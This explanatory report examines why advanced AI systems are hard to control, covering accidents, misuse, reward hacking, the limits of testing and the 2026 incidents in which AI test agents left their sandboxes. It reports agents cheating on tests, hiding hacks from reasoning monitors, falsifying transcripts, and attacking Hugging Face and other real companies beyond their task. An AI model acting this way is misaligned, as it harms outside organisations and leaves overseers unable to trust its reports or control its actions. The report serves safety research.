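# Why Advanced AI Systems Are Hard to Control Once Built: Accidents, Misuse and Hacking Compared with Other Dual-Use Technologies

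## What controlling a technology means, and how control fails

Some technologies are useful but dangerous enough to need controls. Governments track plutonium, laboratories study deadly viruses in sealed facilities, and export rules have covered nerve-agent ingredients and, for a time, encryption software. In the 2020s governments began to ask for similar control over advanced AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the frontier, together with the software and tools through which they act. The states that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit listed misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of such systems. People still disagree about whether a powerful AI system can be contained, stopped, corrected and restricted once it exists, and whether this is harder than it was for the older technologies.

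All of these are dual-use technologies, meaning that their knowledge, materials or products can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Encryption can hide a bank transfer or a blackmailer's messages. With AI, a single skill may serve both purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on experts from more than 30 countries, notes that systems able to write working code also help people create malicious software (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

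### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its makers set up a large network of simple connected units, feed it an enormous number of examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the strength of each connection to improve the outputs. They do not write out the rules for producing those outputs. The connection strengths are numbers called weights, which are stored in a file and determine how the model responds to an input.

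Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Copying the model's weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

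A model is only part of a system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The difference matters for control because many safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful action) are outside the model, in the rest of the system. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filters or account checks. The stolen model would still have its trained habit of refusing certain requests, though anyone who has the weights can try to train it away.

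An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or accounts. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it, but an agent may send an email or delete a folder before anyone notices the mistake.

### Five abilities

The glossary of the 2026 report defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. This definition is adequate for one machine with one owner, but too coarse for a comparison that includes viruses and ciphers, because control fails at different points for different technologies. Control here means five abilities: to predict what a technology will do, to keep it within bounds, to stop it, to correct it, and to decide who uses it.

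Everyday life has examples of each. A driver can predict roughly what the car will do when they press the brake. A farmer's fence keeps a bull in its field. A shopper who sees a scarf caught in an escalator can stop the escalator by pressing the red button. Someone whose house is too hot can turn down the thermostat without replacing the boiler. A pharmacist asks for a prescription before handing over morphine.

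AI developers have a version of all five abilities. Tests before release help to predict a model's behaviour, and a closed computing environment keeps an agent in bounds. Ending the program stops it, further training corrects it, and customer accounts and guarded servers decide who uses it. Some of these abilities can stand in for others. A farmer with a good fence can live with an unpredictable bull. Similarly, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might still control a system that pursues the wrong objectives if the safety measures around it are strong enough. An escalator's red button stops only that escalator, but stopping a product that exists in many copies requires a recall, the withdrawal of every copy already in use, which may be impossible when the copies are files on strangers'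 computers.

It is also unclear what it means for a system to follow an order. Uuk and colleagues use four types of control described by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear an overflowing inbox. Under explicit control, the agent takes the order literally and deletes everything. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and deletes the junk. Under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the user wants, perhaps finding the three messages that need a reply. Under delegated control, it answers them without being asked, presuming the user would approve. Literal obedience is unsafe, and sometimes impossible, since no system can obey the order "disobey me". Yet every step away from it gives the system more room to interpret and makes its behaviour harder to predict, so a developer cannot maximise both usefulness and predictability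 in the same product.

### Accident, misuse and compromise

Control of an AI system can fail through accident, misuse or compromise, and each calls for different remedies. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, whether caused by the model, its surroundings or its operators. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Compromise is the theft or unauthorised takeover of a system. The everyday word "hacking" covers both misuse, such as using a chatbot to break into a bank, and compromise, such as breaking into the chatbot's developer to steal or take over the chatbot.

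*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse, which was already the prevailing one at the time. Its typical accident is a self-driving car that misreads its environment and crashes. People who work on accident risks try to make systems easier to understand and less brittle. Its examples of misuse include faked video used for political disruption. Remedies for misuse address malicious people's motives and their access to the technology.

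Compromise has no settled place in this scheme. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discuss attacks on AI systems under two of these headings. The chapter on cyberattacks covers AI systems as targets, while a box in the chapter on unreliable systems covers hidden instructions that an attacker plants on a website to hijack a visiting agent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database that by March 2025 held 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, gives security weaknesses and attacks their own heading. This category contains 7% of the risks, and 37% of the source documents mention it. These figures count what authors have written about and don't show how often the harm occurs. The practical reason for a separate category is that neither training a model to behave well nor vetting customers keeps intruders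 out.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the categories of accident and misuse miss a good deal because both cover only the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which covers how incentives and competition made the harm likely. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is a contested account of 1914, in which Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

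Their best AI case is the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers or less pressure might have helped.

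The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, advises against treating structural risk as a further category. The Uber crash was an accident and also had structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of all AI risk is "structural". It is more useful to ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk. Structural risk also differs from the systemic risks of the 2026 report, which arise when AI spreads through a whole society and, for example, displaces workers or weakens people's own judgement.

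### Does "accident" let developers off?

The AI researcher David Krueger sharply criticized these labels in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), which is about risks to human survival. He regards most of these risks as structural, like climate change. He argued that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, when developers more likely knew the danger and accepted it. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while many people will trade a little of everyone's safety for a large personal gain. The most common kind of case, in which someone knowingly takes a risk for profit, fits neither word, and the people who took the risk escape blame.

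Several readers replied that engineers do not use the word "accident" this way. Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents even though they blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes pointed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, where a presidential commission with "accident" in its title assigned plenty of blame. Used this way, the word means only that nobody wanted the outcome. Shah added that "structural" may be the more forgiving term, since it suggests that no particular person did wrong, and Krueger conceded the point. Krueger later clarified that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only two categories, and Byrnes agreed with that objection. Neither label fits, for example, if two countries at war each deploy AI systems that do as they are told and the fighting kills everyone.

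The readers have the stronger argument about the word "accident", but Krueger has a fair point about how people hear it. Using the labels to sort causes and judging blame separately would resolve the dispute. A comment under the *Clarifications* post takes a scale of blame from the law, listed here from most to least serious: intent, a side effect the person knew would follow, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance the person should have known about), and pure accident, which no one could have been expected to foresee. The Uber crash was an accident by cause, but its place on the scale depends on what the engineers knew when they disabled the brake.

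The categories can also combine, as in this hypothetical case. A company's hurry to release its next model, a structural cause, leads it to put off a security upgrade. The delay lets an intruder copy the weights, which is compromise. The thief strips out the trained refusals, runs the model as an agent and sets it to extort money from a chain of clinics by locking their billing records, which is misuse. In pursuing that task, the agent also locks a system that schedules dialysis, and patients miss treatment. This last harm is an accident because the thief wanted money and did not intend to hurt patients, though a court would be unlikely to find the thief blameless.

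Rob Bensinger, another of Krueger's respondents, would classify mixed cases as accidents when the user cannot get the system to do what the user wants, which is one way to choose a single label. Keeping all the labels is better for prevention, because each marks a point where someone could have stopped the chain of events. The case also shows that control belongs to a particular person or organization. After the theft, the company can no longer stop or correct the stolen copy of its model, but the thief can. Once the agent strays, the thief can no longer keep it in bounds and may or may not still be able to switch it off.

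### Loss of control

A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the existing definitions support that view. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The first condition excludes a stolen model that obeys its thief, since the thief controls it. The second excludes an agent that operates out of control for an hour until an engineer shuts it down, since the engineer easily regained control.

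Loss of control in this sense would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The report deals mainly with active loss of control, in which systems get round oversight, and distinguishes it from the passive kind, in which people hand over so many decisions that their oversight becomes meaningless. Some experts think the active kind could end in human extinction, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time could not yet cause active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of relevant behaviour in systems up to mid-2025 and found loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than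 an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over from the laboratory to real use.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The sunrise is reliable, but nobody controls it because it happens without anyone's action. On this account, control is always a matter of degree, since no one can foresee every disturbance or command every part. A shepherd, for example, controls a flock without controlling each sheep. Partial loss of control is ordinary, and people often recover from it, as when a truck skids on a wet road and the driver slows down and still delivers the parcels. But a loss at one level can also lead to a loss at the next. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even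 then, most passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

Everyday cases like these already occur with AI. Chin and colleagues cite an agent named Kiro that deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, resulting in an outage of more than 13 hours. They also count courts that struggle with AI-generated evidence and journals overwhelmed by machine-written submissions, because people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Counting such cases is a good way to study how small failures grow into large ones, but it sets much too low a threshold for alarm.

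Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) worry in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that loose definitions of loss of control encourage false alarms. They report that a bill before the US Senate would count any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, a description that fits many software bugs. They propose three degrees, based on how many people an event harms and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps requiring great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. The 2026 report's definition covers strict losses and the bounded losses that are more costly to contain.

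It seems best to keep "loss of control" for that severe range and to name lesser failures after the ability that failed. If an agent leaves its test environment and its developer switches it off the same afternoon, that is a failure of containment. It becomes a loss of control if nobody can switch the agent off without unacceptable losses.

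## Accidents: why training and testing leave behaviour uncertain

Preventing an accident usually begins with knowing what a machine will do. Engineers can learn much of this about a lift or a kettle from its design, because somebody chose each part and can explain its purpose. AI developers instead design a training procedure and then run tests to find out what behaviour it has produced, and both steps leave gaps in their knowledge of what the system will do.

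### How training produces behaviour

The first stage of training adjusts a model's weights until it is good at predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a contract but is not yet a very useful assistant. Later stages rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Developers choose a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a way to score each attempt, such as running automatic checks on the repaired program. The model makes many attempts, and the training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The procedure repeats this cycle across many practice tasks, which developers call environments.

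Developers who want a model to leave other people's files alone can put that rule in its instructions and reward attempts that follow it, but they have to find out afterwards whether the model has learned to follow it reliably. Any such habit is stored among billions of numbers, which no one can yet read as a programmer reads code.

Training can go wrong when the score differs from the aim. A call centre that pays its staff for each finished call will get more finished calls, partly because some staff hang up on difficult customers. A model can also carry behaviour that suited its training tasks into tasks where it does not belong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both faults in one February 2026 training run for Claude Mythos Preview. One reward was meant to encourage honesty, but the model kept earning it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.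 The model also began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because other training environments had included one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

Those faults were easy to see, but finding every fault is harder. By that spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for problems that ranged from exploitable scoring to broken tasks. In some cases its monitors had detected the problem earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the alert as false.

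### Reward hacking

Developers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not want. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that rates at the high end were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

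This wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking. The individual figures are rough, however. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also depend on the tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules prohibit. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it had tested on hacking exercises had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute regards its figures as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.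 It also cautions that such cheating need not involve anything like a human intention to deceive.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models hacking exercises with increasingly strict instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test system itself. Before the warnings, models passed an average of 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A developer who relied on the pass rate would have misjudged both the models' abilities and their behaviour.

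Cheating on a programming exercise does little harm in itself, but it may generalise to more serious misbehaviour. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed environment and attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same hacking simulations. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar effect. After training on minor cheats, a model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Those tasks were artificial and resembled one another, which makes generalisation easier. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production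 RL*, another team repeated an earlier experiment with open models and reliably got reward hacking, but found wider misbehaviour only in some of its tests. Training on small cheats does seem to lead to serious misbehaviour, but not consistently, which makes the effect hard to predict.

### A penalty that hid the problem

One remedy is to penalise cheating wherever it shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the penalty also applied to the written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that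 the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Anthropic also tries not to apply such penalties to written reasoning, but found in 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

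### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests study one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem whose automatic checks included a faulty one that no correct program could pass. The agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty check, which its instructions forbade.

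Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

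Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw the reviewed cheats went on to cheat. Agents may treat an acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows a stuck agent code that passes. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

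The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty check. The jump from 7% to 94% matters most for prediction, because the weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. Someone who had tested the agents singly, however many times, would not have expected it.

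### What a clean test record proves

Suppose, more favourably, that the tests do resemble real use and that the model passes all of them. Let *p* be its true chance of failing on any one use. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck, so the record allows the tester to rule out large values. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

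(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

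A system that passes a hundred thousand tests without a failure could still fail 30,000 times in a billion uses. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but no one can tell from those tests alone. A popular product can reach a billion uses quickly. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. If each of them made one request a week, they would make a billion requests in ten days.

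Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. Giving the wrong oven temperature usually does little, but if an agent wipes a company's records, even one failure may be too many. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one. If a model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, a perfect score on 25 scenarios would leave an upper bound of about 11% on its failure rate, however often the tester repeated them.

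### When tests differ from use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate under the conditions of the test. This bound applies to real use only if the tests are a fair sample of it, and nobody knows what a fair sample would be for a general-purpose system. Customers connect agents to software the developer has never seen and give them jobs no tester thought of. An agent may also read the work of other agents, as in Vaid's teams.

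A worse problem arises when a model can tell a test from real use, because it may behave differently in each. Many drivers slow down for a speed camera, so the speeds it records are a poor guide to speeds on the rest of the road, and a more accurate camera would not help. Similarly, running more tests that the model can recognise only gives a more precise measure of how it behaves in such tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real use for a test. In several test escapes in 2026, Claude models that had been told their surroundings were simulated may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

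Developers can find rare faults sooner than plain sampling would by searching for the situations most likely to cause trouble. The rule of three then no longer applies, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was. Developers can also learn from real use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, holds 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many uses went well, but they are a good source of ideas for tests.

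### How aircraft and reactors earn approval

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. If a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent pumps both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion. Engineers know the pump's failure rate from long experience with similar pumps, and they know how metal fatigues and corrodes. Reactor designers use similar arithmetic to estimate how often a core might melt. In most power reactors, the chain reaction also weakens as the fuel heats up, which makes accidents less likely.

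The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

Testing already had limits for ordinary software long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, NASA, 1993) argues that testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high software reliability. Programs fail because of design mistakes rather than wear, so there is no table of failure rates to consult, and two copies of a program will make the same mistake on the same input. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on ten thousand. Having separate teams write separate versions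 does not solve the problem, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and showing that the versions fail independently would also require an infeasible amount of testing.

Aviation regulators avoid this problem by asking for a different kind of evidence for the most critical flight software: written requirements, code that an inspector can trace back to them, and tests that exercise every decision in the code. Nuclear engineers may also avoid relying on software alone. At Sizewell B, a British power station, a second protection system that uses no software backs up the computerised one.

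These methods suit advanced AI systems poorly, partly because an inspector cannot trace a weight to a requirement. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents come from broken parts and the system does not learn or develop new abilities. They argue that an AI system may be dangerous even when every part works as intended. Vaid's reviewer is a small example, since it rejected nearly every cheat and cheating still spread. Barrett and colleagues recommend a method that looks for hazards in the interactions between people, software and machines. This method can reveal a missing safeguard but, like testing, it does not provide the system's failure rate.

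Certification can miss dangerous faults. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX even though one faulty sensor could cause its flight-control program to push the nose down. After two crashes, however, engineers could find the faulty logic and rewrite it. By contrast, a month after Anthropic disclosed its test escapes, it was still investigating whether its models had known that they were on the real internet.

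### What developers can claim

Developers can make some modest claims with confidence, such as that a new model cheats less often than the old one on the same tests. A claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe needs much more support. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (roughly, behaviour at odds with what people want) was low. The independent evaluation group METR examined the evidence for this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

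METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It is reasonable to argue that weak safeguards are enough for a model with limited abilities, but that argument has to be made again for each more capable model, and at some point it will no longer be true.

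Tests are much better at finding a fault than at proving that none exists. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is good evidence that testing before release can catch serious faults and that a company will sometimes delay a release because of them, but it does not show how many faults the same tests miss.

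GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Improvement after a failed test can mean that the developer has removed the fault, or that training has only taught the model to pass the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its result is therefore better evidence of real improvement than a higher score on OpenAI's own tests would be.

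## Accidents: AI systems that left their test environments, and pathogens that left laboratories

Tests can cause accidents. To measure how well a model can break into computers, developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking and give agents practice targets to attack. They usually do this in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the developer's other systems and often from the internet. In 2026, agents in tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked or tried to attack real organisations.

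### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May 2026, when agents meant to work separately started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around the same time. The main events followed over the next two months.

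| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym. On-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic knocks out the shared service, staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
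| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI leads staff back to the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them. |
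| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

During the intrusion, agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI's monitoring never directly detected the attack on Hugging Face.

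The agents were trying to do well on the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents could not solve them honestly, so they looked for ways to cheat, which is a large-scale case of reward hacking.

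OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated on the board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group. They had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but expected a further check, which OpenAI did not run, to expose them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

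METR's investigation was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, investigating questions and dates they had agreed with the company. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or the training that produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions. The researchers could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their records missed a small share of the activity, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

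METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of their errors, expected others, and could not rule out deliberate deception. The message counts are probably more reliable than the account of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did, because that account depended more on the AI analysis.

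### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), based on a review of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

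The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. Each run was an exercise in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

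In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package stayed up for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to access the company's database.

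In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort a task whose target was offline, but it could not, and it broke into other people's systems. In July, Anthropic tried to contact the victims of the first three incidents. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

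### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models arguably had good reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. On 31 August Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. The two faults it described were biased reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

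The first account had relied heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what it believed. For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model at chosen points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier part of the run. These copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real, so being in the middle of the task evidently changed how the model interpreted the signs.

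In July Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped once it realised that its target was real. But when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

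Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often customers create similar conditions, so these figures don't show how often the models would do harm in ordinary use. The newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, as they were in this test.

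Anthropic found no single cause, but identified one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. In Anthropic's tests, the version without these exercises was slightly less well aligned, but employees found it more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now regards releasing that version as a mistake.

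### Cases at Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Incidents at two other developers also involved Irregular's environments. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in an outside service. Irregular called this the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Google later confirmed Gemini had hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test. A contractor that serves several developers can give them all the same weakness, much as one burst engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on the DC-10.

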